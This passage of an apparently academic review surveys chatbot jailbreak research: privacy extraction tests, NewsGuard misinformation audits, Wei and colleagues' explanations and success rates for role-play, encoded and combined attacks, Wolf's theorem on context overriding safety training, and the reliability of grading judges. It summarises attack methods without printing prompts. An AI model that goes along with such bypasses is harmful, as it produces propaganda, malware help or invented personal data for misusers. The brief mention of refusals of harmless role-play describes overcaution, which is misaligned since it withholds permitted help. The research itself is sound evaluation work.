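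The 100 less frequent addresses are a poor control because they differ from the others in two ways: their owners appeared less often in the emails, and the addresses were outside the company, which made them harder to guess. ChatGPT got none of them right, as would be expected whether it had memorized the other addresses or guessed them. The phone numbers are a better control because nobody can derive one from a name, and ChatGPT got none of the 300 Enron numbers right. Some answers had at least six correct digits in a row, but this is weak evidence of memorization because colleagues in one office often share an area code and exchange.

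The best evidence of memorisation is that ChatGPT, in a separate case, reproduced a long Enron email word for word. The Enron dataset was therefore probably in the training data, but this doesn't show how many of the addresses ChatGPT had memorised.

Microsoft's new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, was far more accurate. Asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. It could look up each professor's web page, so it didn't need to rely on memorized data. It also restored an address that its owner had disguised to keep automated programs from collecting it. The information was public and the researchers used no jailbreak prompt, so this was hardly a bypass. They saw a risk that spammers and fraudsters could gather contact details in bulk with almost no effort.

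### Why the demonstrations found no private data

Derner and Batistič had seen no private personal data in their hand-made demonstrations, even while ChatGPT was playing a role. This is compatible with the later results, because they covered six classes of risk and had room for only a few conversations about personal information, while Li's team asked about hundreds of people. At the 4 percent success rate for professors, a tester who asked about ten people would have about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing.

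The two teams also meant different things by personal data. Most privacy laws treat a professor's office address on a university page as personal data, but few people would call it private. The Enron emails, too, had been online for years. Derner and Batistič did not count public details of this kind as private data.

They had suspected ChatGPT of inventing some of the details it gave, and Li's figures indicate how common this was. With the multi-step prompt, ChatGPT offered an email address for 97 of the 100 people who appeared less frequently, all wrong. For the professors it offered 48 addresses, but only two were right, and a user without the correct list could not have told which.

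### False news and NewsGuard's first audit

NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, tested ChatGPT in January 2023. For *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) took 100 false narratives from the company's database of 1,131. They used narratives from before 2022 because ChatGPT had little training data on later events. They asked for articles, essays and scripts that advanced each narrative, often in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist or a state news agency. ChatGPT wrote the requested text for 80 of the 100 narratives.

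The study tested what a propagandist could obtain from ChatGPT. Brewster and colleagues wrote that it did not show how an ordinary user would come across misinformation. Many of the requests already contained the falsehood, so the 80 percent figure measures how often ChatGPT would write it up when asked, and is weak evidence of how it would have answered a neutral question. The team noted that ChatGPT often gave accurate information when they used it like a search engine, but they did not count those cases, so the study lacks that baseline.

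The team also made up to five attempts at some narratives. If every narrative had received five independent attempts, a success rate of about 28 percent per attempt would have been enough to produce 80 of 100. The true rate was probably higher, since many narratives needed fewer tries, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts. The phrase "80% of the time" in its introduction is therefore not quite accurate, because the team measured the share of narratives produced, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

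Deciding which replies counted as failures also required judgment. An article denying Russia's part in the downing of flight MH17 also mentioned that investigators had traced the missile to territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Many other replies carried a warning, usually at the end, where a propagandist could delete it. Counting these replies as failures is reasonable in a test of deliberate misuse, but it would be too strict in a test of whether readers come away misinformed.

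NewsGuard repeated the test on GPT-4 in March 2023 with the same 100 narratives. NewsGuard's *Few Americans trust generative AI models to avoid spreading misinformation* reports that GPT-4 produced all of them, and Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) adds that its texts contained fewer disclosures. Liu's team had found GPT-4 harder to bypass than GPT-3.5 in most scenarios, so an average over many harms could easily have hidden its worse performance on misinformation. In August 2023 NewsGuard ran another test with a random sample of 100 narratives. ChatGPT with GPT-4 produced 98 and Google's Bard produced 80.

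### The figure since 2024

NewsGuard later changed the design. In a 2024 audit of Russian disinformation, its staff put each of 19 narratives to ten chatbots in three forms: a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and an open request for disinformation (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*). The August 2025 audit used the same three forms with ten false claims from the news (Euronews, 2025).

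| Audit | Chatbots | False claims repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Russian narratives | 10 | 31.75% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% |

The last figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 and provides a report of the results on request.

Comparing these rates with the 80 percent of 2023 can't show progress, because every request in the earlier test aimed to produce a false narrative, while only one of the three forms of prompt in the newer design does. The newer figures are also averages over about ten companies. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists results for individual chatbots in August 2025, when ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40 percent of its replies, Gemini in about 17 percent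 and Claude in 10 percent. With 30 prompts per chatbot, these percentages correspond to 12, 5 and 3 replies.

Ten claims are a small sample. If every chatbot repeats one of them in all three forms, the average rises by ten percentage points. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared August 2025 with August 2024. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the July 2025 rate at 20 percent, so the same comparison a month earlier would have found almost no change.

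Part of the rise also reflects fewer refusals. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no answer to 31 percent of the prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. Counting only the prompts they answered, the share of false replies was

August 2024: 18 / (100 − 31) = 26%

August 2025: 35 / 100 = 35%

NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposes them to propaganda sites. Many of the failures the audits now record therefore occur because chatbots don't recognise bad sources. This can happen even when the user is honest, and resistance to jailbreak prompts would not prevent it.

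### What a single measure gains and misses

A measure designed for one kind of harm can identify failed bypasses that a general measure would miss. Liu's team accepted any coherent reply as a success, so it would have counted all 97 of ChatGPT's wrong email addresses as successful bypasses. Li's team could check the addresses against a list and count none. The narrow studies could also isolate what changed the results. Deshpande's team gave the model the same targets with and without a persona, and the March 2023 audit used the same narratives on two models.

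Studying one kind of harmful output made the results more precise but narrower. Li's results for email addresses can't be extended to medical records, and a persona that gets a chatbot to produce insults might fail to get it to write malware. Zhuo's team avoided this narrowness by testing several harms in a single study, but had only 43 to 100 cases for each of its main tests and no common scale for comparing a false answer with an insult.

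None of these teams observed ordinary users. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) came closer to everyday use for false news. NPR journalists worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They did better than traditional search results, while the AI summaries above those results did worse. NewsGuard's own audits don't include a comparison with search results, and without one it is hard to say whether a failure rate of 28 percent leaves people worse informed than they would otherwise be. But the NPR test can't replace the January 2023 audit, because NPR's journalists asked about false claims and did not try to get the chatbots to write propaganda.

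## Explanations of why safety training failed

The bulk tests and the forum study measured how often jailbreak prompts worked, but they could not show why. Two papers proposed explanations in 2023. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, April) argued mathematically that training can't rule out unwanted text if it only makes that text rare. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July) proposed two weaknesses in safety training and tested new jailbreak prompts based on them.

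### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse disallowed requests. These goals seldom conflict in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues argued that a jailbreak prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless or by continuing a text in a way that was very rare in its training data. The model's training to avoid both can outweigh its training to refuse.

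The conflict is already present in the RLHF formula for InstructGPT, which rewards replies that score well but sets a price on drifting away from the earlier model. If training maximised that formula perfectly, the result would be

odds of refusing = odds of refusing before RLHF × e^(d/β)

where d is the refusal's lead over the answer in the reward model's scores and β is the price of drifting. Suppose the last factor is 1,000. If the earlier model would have refused once for every ten answers, the trained model refuses 100 times for every answer. If a prompt makes a refusal so unnatural that the earlier model would have refused once for every 100,000 answers, the trained model refuses only once for every 100. Real training only approximates this, and the reward model may score replies differently inside a jailbreak prompt. But the same training can clearly produce a model that nearly always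 refuses a direct request and nearly always answers a reworded one.

### Mismatched generalisation

A model's first round of training covers far more varied text than its safety training, which uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary language. In the first round, the model learns to read rare languages, codes and unusual formats, and instruction tuning then enables it to follow instructions in many of them. If a request arrives in a form that the safety examples did not cover, the model may understand and answer it instead of refusing. Kang and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in January 2023 by changing the form of their requests.

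The two hypotheses imply different fixes. A provider could close a gap in coverage by adding the missing kinds of input to the safety training, if it could think of them all. More examples would help less with a conflict between goals, because the provider also has to decide which goal takes priority. A model that gives refusal more weight will refuse harmless requests more often.

### The experiment

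Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 through the providers' APIs in late April and early May 2023. They collected the data for each model within six days, in case the provider updated the model. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word each time.

Their main set had 32 requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. The providers had used examples like these in safety training, so a model should have been well prepared for them. For a second set, GPT-4 wrote 500 requests, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked directly. They did not look at the remaining 317 until they had collected the replies, so they could not have adjusted their prompts to fit these requests.

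As controls, the researchers sent every request in the main set directly and combined every jailbreak prompt with a harmless question to check whether the model could still answer sensibly. They read the replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, harmful answers to the request, and unclear cases, such as replies based on a misreading of the question. They counted only the harmful answers as successes, regardless of quality.

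The researchers tested 30 conditions, including direct requests and four popular role-play prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the 32 requests.

| Successful attempts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Four role-play prompts | 108 of 128 | 57 of 128 | 3 of 128 |
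| Requests in an encoded form | 1 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Three prompts combining several weaknesses | 2 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 74 of 96 |

Direct requests almost never succeeded, so nearly every success in the other rows is a real bypass. This baseline is cleaner than the one in the bulk tests.

The best combined prompt succeeded 30 times out of 32 on GPT-4, and another succeeded 27 times on Claude. The same two prompts succeeded on 93 and 89 percent of the 317 unseen requests, respectively, so their success was not limited to the first set. The paper's headline figure of 100 percent is instead the share of requests for which at least one of 28 methods worked. On the larger set, where the researchers tried only three prompts, that share was 96 percent for GPT-4 and 99 percent for Claude.

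To test competing objectives more directly, the researchers altered two simple prompts to remove the supposed conflict while keeping most of the wording. One prompt exploited the model's tendency to continue a reply in keeping with its opening words. On GPT-4 it succeeded 7 times out of 32, and the altered version succeeded twice. This is weak evidence, because a gap that large would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the two versions were equally effective. The other prompt exploited the model's tendency to obey rules about wording. It succeeded 8 times and its altered version never did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

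The new prompts are better evidence for the two hypotheses than the classification of old ones, because it is easy to fit one of the hypotheses to a bypass afterward, and many prompts fit both. On both GPT-4 and Claude, the best prompts written from the hypotheses beat the best of the four from the website, although the researchers say that variants of some of their ideas were already circulating. They had no access to the models' weights or training data and acknowledge that they could confirm the hypotheses only indirectly.

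### Whether larger models would be safer

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves. Conflicts between goals come from what developers train the model to do, which does not change with its size. Gaps in the coverage of safety training may even grow, because a more capable model can interpret more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 usually could not interpret the encoded requests, while GPT-4 could and answered a third of them.

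The comparison also contains counterevidence. Role-play prompts succeeded about half as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and almost never on Claude. The researchers write that every role-play attack on Claude failed, although their table lists three successes for one prompt that combined role-play with another weakness. They suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play. Under two of the four prompts Claude also failed to answer the harmless question, so the training may have made it refuse role-play regardless of the question. A provider could evidently resolve this one conflict in favour of refusal by making the model somewhat less useful, but this did not protect Claude from the combined prompts.

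GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in training as well as size, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of scale. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models of many sizes within the same families, using strings of text that a program had optimised to cause errors. Without safety training, size did not reliably help. In one family, some models were easier to fool when identifying spam than a model with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. In a family of safety-trained chat models, however, each larger model resisted harmful requests better than the next smaller one. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning more from each example of an attack.

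Researchers also compared the computing power that attackers and defenders use. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often, but the attackers' advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continued, defence could eventually require less computing power than attack. Most of this evidence comes from classification tasks such as spotting spam, so it applies only loosely to a person rewording a request to a chatbot.

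Later comparisons point in different directions:

| Study | Models | Relation between size and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Small language models | Almost none overall (correlation +0.11), but larger models did worse against two attacks written in readable language |
| June 2025 | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | One automated attack rose from 33 to 55 percent |
| October 2026 | Seven models | Larger models tended to do better (correlation −0.64), but the trend was not statistically significant |

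The first row comes from *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), which attributes the two exceptions to larger models understanding the manipulations better, much as Wei and colleagues had suggested. The second comes from *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), in which larger GPT models lost less of their resistance. In the seven-model comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded in 62 percent of attempts against a model with 7 billion parameters and 31 percent against one with 3 billion. Who trained a model, and how, seems to matter at least as much as its size. The claim that scale alone is not enough has held up well, but the stronger suggestion that scale makes models easier to bypass is true only of some attacks and training methods.

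### Whether safeguards must be as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues concluded from the same results that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, which they called safety-capability parity. A filter can't identify a harmful message it can't decode. People who label training data have the same difficulty with disguised text, and this difficulty could grow as models learn subtler ways of writing.

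This is a good argument against a weak filter that lets through whatever it can't understand, but a filter can also block text it can't read. That would block some text from programmers and others with honest reasons to use unusual formats, and the provider would have to decide whether this was acceptable. A weak filter may also catch a dangerous reply in plain language even if the request was disguised, since recognising dangerous text usually takes less skill than writing it. So parity is one way to close the gap, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the only way.

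A guard can be as capable as the chatbot it protects and still be ineffective. In Shen's test of NeMo Guardrails, the same model served as both guard and chatbot, and the guard stopped very little. It also matters whether the guard and the chatbot fail in different ways.

### A calculation of how context changes behaviour

Wolf and colleagues offered an explanation that didn't depend on any particular trick. They treated a language model as a mixture of two parts, one that produces unwanted text and one that doesn't. Safety training gives the first part a small weight. Every word in the prompt is then evidence about which part is producing the text, since some texts are far more typical of one part than of the other.

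Suppose that each word of context is, on average, more probable under the unwanted part by a log-ratio b. With b = 0.1, for example, a typical word is about 10.5 percent more probable there, because e^0.1 is 1.105. By the ordinary rule for updating odds, each word multiplies the odds by e^b, so after n words

odds of the unwanted part = a/(1 − a) × e^(bn)

Take a weight of one in a million (a = 0.000001) and b = 0.1. The odds are even when e^(0.1n) equals 999,999, which gives

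n = ln(999,999) / 0.1 ≈ 138 words

The change is slow at first and then abrupt. The unwanted part's share is still only about 2 percent after 100 words, but more than 98 percent after 180.

Better safety training only modestly increases the amount of text a user needs to overcome it. If the provider makes the unwanted part a thousand times rarer, with a weight of one in a billion, the odds are even after about 207 words instead of 138, an increase of half. Sampling many replies and delivering the best one has a similarly small effect. With 100 replies to choose from, Wolf and colleagues' formula adds ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 words.

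They also suspected that RLHF could partly defeat its own purpose, but left this as an open conjecture. Training might make unwanted text rarer, which would lower a, but also more distinctive, which would raise b. In one comparison they estimated that b was five times as large in a chat model as in the same model before RLHF. As an illustration, if RLHF reduced a from one in a thousand to one in a million and raised b from 0.02 to 0.1, the length needed for even odds would fall from 345 words to 138.

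Their paper counts sentences rather than words. In a later version, they tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They could not extract the model's unwanted part, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and gave the original model text from the copy as context. The original model took on the same attitudes after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a fixed instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Disagreeable opinions are a much milder failure than instructions for a crime, which a provider may have suppressed far more thoroughly.

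### What the theorem assumes

The mixture is the least controversial assumption, since training text comes from many sources and one can always sort them into two groups. The result depends more on the following conditions:

- The weight a is above zero. If training removed the unwanted behaviour completely, no prompt could bring it back.
- The two parts remain different however long the prompt is, so that further words keep adding evidence. If b shrinks towards zero, the prompt has to be longer or may never suffice.
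- The unwanted part stays unwanted whatever the prompt contains.
- The user can supply enough text of the right kind. The proof takes that text from the unwanted part itself, which a member of the public can't reach, and the provider may limit the length of a prompt.

The theorem therefore concerns whether a prompt exists, not how long a person would need to find it. It also covers only the next sentence, so a model could produce one unwanted sentence and then refuse to continue.

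The theorem does not cover external filters because it describes only how likely the model is to write each reply. A filter can block a prompt before the model reads it or discard the reply afterwards, so that the user receives nothing, however high the odds in the formula are. By contrast, a system that chooses the best of 100 replies always delivers one of them. The text that shifts the odds most is also the most typical of the unwanted part, so a filter might recognise it more easily. Filters can fail for other reasons, but this calculation does not show that they must.

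Derner and Batistič saw that ChatGPT tended to drop a forbidden role after starting to play it, which does not fit the formula well. Under the formula, the chatbot's own replies in the role are further evidence for it, so the role should grow firmer. Besides the limit on how much text the model could read, a possible reason is that the user's later questions counted as evidence against the role.

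### Tests since 2025

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a closely related formula on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed the models up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the models were to answer a new yes-or-no question in the same way. As the number of examples grew, the models' behaviour changed slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour in conditions not used to fit it.

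However, each new example added less evidence than the one before. The odds therefore grow more slowly than in the simple calculation, where every word counts equally. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models learn patterns from their context, gives a formula for the tipping point in such a case. Applied to the example above, it becomes

n = (13.8 / 0.1)^(1/(1 − s))

where s measures how quickly the evidence loses force. With s = 0 the answer is again 138 words. With s = 0.25 it is about 710, and with s = 0.5 about 19,000. These values of s are only illustrations, but they show that the figure of 138 words is very sensitive to the assumption of equal evidence. The qualitative point survives, since enough context still tips the balance as long as the evidence keeps accumulating. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a similar account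 also treats harmless examples in the context as evidence in the opposite direction.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. If those words don't form a refusal, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. This gives a more concrete mechanism for one kind of competing objectives, because a conflict over the opening words can determine the whole reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained it to assess a request at greater length before deciding whether to answer. In this model, the effect of training was spread across the assessment, and when the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed with it.

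In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues kept both of Wei's hypotheses and added a third weakness, lack of robustness. This occurs when safety training included a kind of harmful request, but with too few examples for the model to refuse reliably after small changes. Their taxonomy also has a category for attacks that exploit several weaknesses together. They classified published attacks and ran no experiment, so they have not shown that their scheme predicts anything Wei's two hypotheses do not.

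Combined attacks remain a problem for newer models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining familiar manipulations caused an open OpenAI model's safeguards to fail in five of seven harm categories, up from one.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a more controlled test of generalisation, conducted outside chatbots. Researchers trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in simulated drone flights and in office tasks for a language model. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the tasks they had practised, but on new tasks, those with the safe teacher did considerably worse. Safe behaviour may therefore be harder to carry over to new situations even when a model has learned it well. If so, a shortage of examples does not fully explain mismatched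 generalisation. However, flying a drone around obstacles is only loosely related to refusing a request, so the finding needs a direct test on refusals.

### Role-play and unenforced policies

Nearly all of Liu's 78 prompts used pretending, and the competing-objectives account explains why that worked better than the other accounts do. Playing a character is a harmless task that users often request and that instruction tuning rewards. The questions were in ordinary English, so the failure can't be explained by safety training not covering an unfamiliar form. Wolf's formula is also compatible with the result, since a long description of an unscrupulous character would favour the unwanted part. But under that formula length should matter independently of the instructions, and the bulk tests did not vary the two separately.

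Later in 2023, GPT-3.5 began to refuse known jailbreak prompts but often complied again after small changes in wording. This fits mismatched generalisation, because the new wording should have made little difference if OpenAI had resolved the conflict between role-play and refusal in general. The two hypotheses are therefore complementary here, since the conflict explains the original weakness and narrow safety training explains its return.

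None of the explanations is needed for the policies that OpenAI did not enforce. GPT-4 had not refused Liu's direct questions on those subjects, so there was no refusal for another goal to outweigh. The model apparently had no training to refuse these plain questions. This could be called a gap in the coverage of safety training, but it differs from mismatched generalisation, in which refusals fail to extend to unfamiliar input. In Wolf's terms, the weight a was already close to one before the user added anything. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing requests that the models refused, so their hypotheses apply only to the scenarios in which a jailbreak prompt made a difference.

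## Whether a successful bypass gave a harmful answer

When a model doesn't refuse, its reply may still be vague, off topic or wrong. Most early studies counted such replies as successes. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the safeguards had worked, and checking the quality of thousands of answers would have taken far more work.

### What the early studies counted

| Study | What counted as a success | A confident but wrong answer |
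|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Neither the filters nor the model's refusals reacted | Success |
| Liu and colleagues | A coherent reply with disallowed content | Success |
| Wei and colleagues | A harmful answer to the request, whatever its quality | Success |
| Shen and colleagues | An answer to the question, not just general remarks | Success |
| Yu and colleagues | Any score above 0 on a scale of 0 to 3 | Success |
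| Li and colleagues | The correct email address or phone number | Failure |

Kang's team recorded whether the model refused, Liu's team whether its reply broke policy, and Wei's and Shen's teams whether it answered the question. The same reply can count as a success by some of these measures and not by others. If a user asks for malware and the model, playing an abusive character, only insults him, it hasn't refused and it has broken the policy on abusive language, but it hasn't answered the question.

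The right criterion depends on the harm. A safeguard should withhold the text itself when it is an insult or propaganda, so a toxicity score or a reader's verdict may be enough. For malware or instructions for a fraud, the harm depends largely on whether the answer works. Few researchers checked this in 2023. Li's team compared contact details with a list, and Kang's team had people rate scam emails, but the bulk tests included no comparable check on code or instructions.

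### Grading answers by usefulness

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that they could not reproduce a published result. Another team had reported that just translating requests into a language with few speakers succeeded against GPT-4 43 percent of the time, and had printed the beginning of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test, most replies were empty or incoherent, and the full texts contained nothing a reader could have acted on.

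They blamed part of the problem on poor questions. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests written by a language model, 24 were for bomb-making instructions. One question in Shen's collection was whether the user had cancer, based on symptoms it didn't list. Another set included a question about cannabis that GPT-4 readily answered without a jailbreak prompt.

The StrongREJECT test set has 313 questions in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. About 70 percent of the questions are new, some written by the researchers and some by language models. The rest come from earlier sets and an OpenAI system card. The researchers kept only questions that the major providers' latest models refused. A person with internet access also had to be able to write a good answer within an hour. This limit makes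 the replies easier to grade and safer to publish, but the set therefore can't show whether a chatbot gives more help than a search engine.

A second language model grades each reply. It decides whether the chatbot refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers calculate

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

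A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

Scoring replies for usefulness as well as refusal can change a result considerably. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests with a jailbreak prompt and gets 80 replies that are not refusals, with an average usefulness of 0.3.

success by absence of refusal = 80 / 100 = 80%

success by usefulness = (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 24%

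The lower figure is an average, so it could come from 24 perfect answers and 56 worthless ones, or from 80 answers that are all rather poor. The first outcome would be much more useful to a criminal.

### Agreement with human judges

To test the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate replies to 60 of the questions. The replies came from four models, which the researchers had prompted using 17 bypass methods. Few of the methods worked on the first three models, so the researchers added a fourth that its developers had trained not to refuse. They collected scores for 1,361 replies before their $2,500 budget ran out. The table compares four automatic judges with these human scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

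| Automatic judge | Average overstatement | Average size of error | Agreement on the ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT grader | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The last column gives the rank correlation with human scores for GPT-3.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Searching for refusal phrases, which counts every reply without one as a success, tended to rank the methods in the wrong order.

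The published averages imply that people gave about three quarters of the replies a score of 0, and that the phrase search still counted about 65 percent of those as successes. StrongREJECT's advantage came mostly from recognising worthless replies. On replies with some harmful content, its average error was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for an older judge based on GPT-4.

A convincing answer can also be false. ChatGPT gave Li's team dozens of specific, plausible but wrong email addresses. StrongREJECT's grader might well have given them high scores, because it is better at measuring whether a reply looks useful than whether it would work.

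### Fewer refusals, worse answers

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 bypass methods with all 313 questions on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3.1. Only two methods had an average score above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective methods used another language model to rewrite the request or argue for it.

Taking the best reply to each question from all the methods raised the average score on GPT-4o to 0.95. This is partly due to selection, because the highest of dozens of scores is more likely to be one that the grader set too high. An attacker would also have to try all the methods and recognise the best answer. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that GPT-4o was safe because most methods did badly.

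A low score could mean that the model still refused or that it answered badly. To distinguish between the two, the researchers ran two experiments in which refusals were not a factor. In the first, they applied each method to the disallowed questions and sent them to the model that its developers had trained not to refuse. In the second, they applied the methods to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

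This makes sense when a method disguises the request, since the model has to decode the text as well as answer it. GPT-3.5 usually failed to decode such text in Wei's tests. But it's only a tendency, and the researchers single out the two methods based on another language model as genuinely effective. The 2023 success rates therefore probably overstate how often users got useful answers, but no single correction would fit them all. Liu's prompts, for example, were mostly role-play in plain English, which may have reduced answer quality less than an unusual encoding would.

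### Shared test sets

While Souly's team worked on grading, others tried to make results comparable. *HarmBench* (2024) reports a common test of 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench's developers standardised the assumptions about the attacker, the list of harmful behaviours and the scoring procedure. They sorted the behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form, separating requests with a realistic background story from plain ones. They also released the classifier that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

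*JailbreakBench* (2024) focuses more on replication. It archives the prompts used in attacks, applies the same measures to every attack and defence, and keeps a public ranking. Other researchers can then check a claimed success rate, which they could not do for the role prompt that Derner and Batistič withheld. However, providers can train their models against a public archive, as OpenAI may have done with forum prompts in 2023.

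If Liu's and Shen's teams had used the same questions and the same judge, their different results for GPT-4 would have been easier to explain. Even with a shared test set, researchers can disagree about what should count as harmful. HarmBench's classifier gives only a yes or a no, so a barely useful answer can get the same label as a complete one.

### Errors by automatic judges

A shared judge can also be wrong in a consistent way. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data. Precision is the share of the judge's successes that people also counted as successes. Recall is the share of the human-confirmed successes that the judge found. Together they determine how far off the reported rate is:

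reported ASR / human ASR = recall / precision

A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would have counted about 1.17 times as many successes as people did. Three general chat models used as judges had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would have counted less than a tenth as many successes as people did. Two teams using different judges could therefore publish very different success rates for the same replies.

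Gao also tried to make the trained classifier give wrong verdicts. Superficial changes to the replies rarely worked, but an attack that used the classifier's internal workings reversed 21 of 30 correct, high-confidence verdicts. This weakness probably matters more when a provider uses such a classifier as an external filter, because users then have a reason to evade it.

A judge's errors can differ from model to model, which can make comparisons between models unsound. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a test in which a judge that followed fixed rules gave an attack success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet, so Haiku went from looking safer than Sonnet to looking much less safe.

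In October 2026, researchers were still working on how to judge whether a successful bypass gave a harmful answer. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a judging method based on reconstructing the question, and reports false positives and false negatives separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a procedure that runs from test design to grading and reporting, because choices at any stage can affect a model's result.

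### Evidence from real misuse

Even a perfect judge of a chatbot's answers can't tell what people do with them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, made an early official attempt to assess the danger in *ChatGPT*, published on 27 March 2023. Its experts tried out criminal uses in workshops, at first with GPT-3.5. When they checked GPT-4, all the uses they had identified still worked.

These workshops were demonstrations by specialists, not a count of real crimes. Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but its example was a demonstration by the security company Check Point. Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT supplied was freely available online and that the malicious programs were basic. It worried mainly that ChatGPT would save beginners time and let fraudsters write convincing messages in languages they barely knew.

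Better evidence has since come from the providers, who can read the conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describe accounts the company banned. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

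| Case | Source | What the users obtained | Whether they needed a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | OpenAI, 2025 | Pieces of code with legitimate uses | Apparently not for the pieces; the model refused openly malicious requests |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts | OpenAI, 2025 | Polite emails and help with code | None described |
| Fake dating agency | OpenAI, 2026 | Adverts, messages and translations | None described |
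| Fake law firms | OpenAI, 2026 | Mostly translations, also forged membership cards | None described |
| Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | OpenAI, 2026 | Edited status reports | The model refused to plan the campaign |
| 832 banned accounts | Guru and colleagues | Help with malware in 560 accounts | Not stated |
| Russian espionage group | Anthropic, 2026 | Automation of much of its hacking | Not stated |

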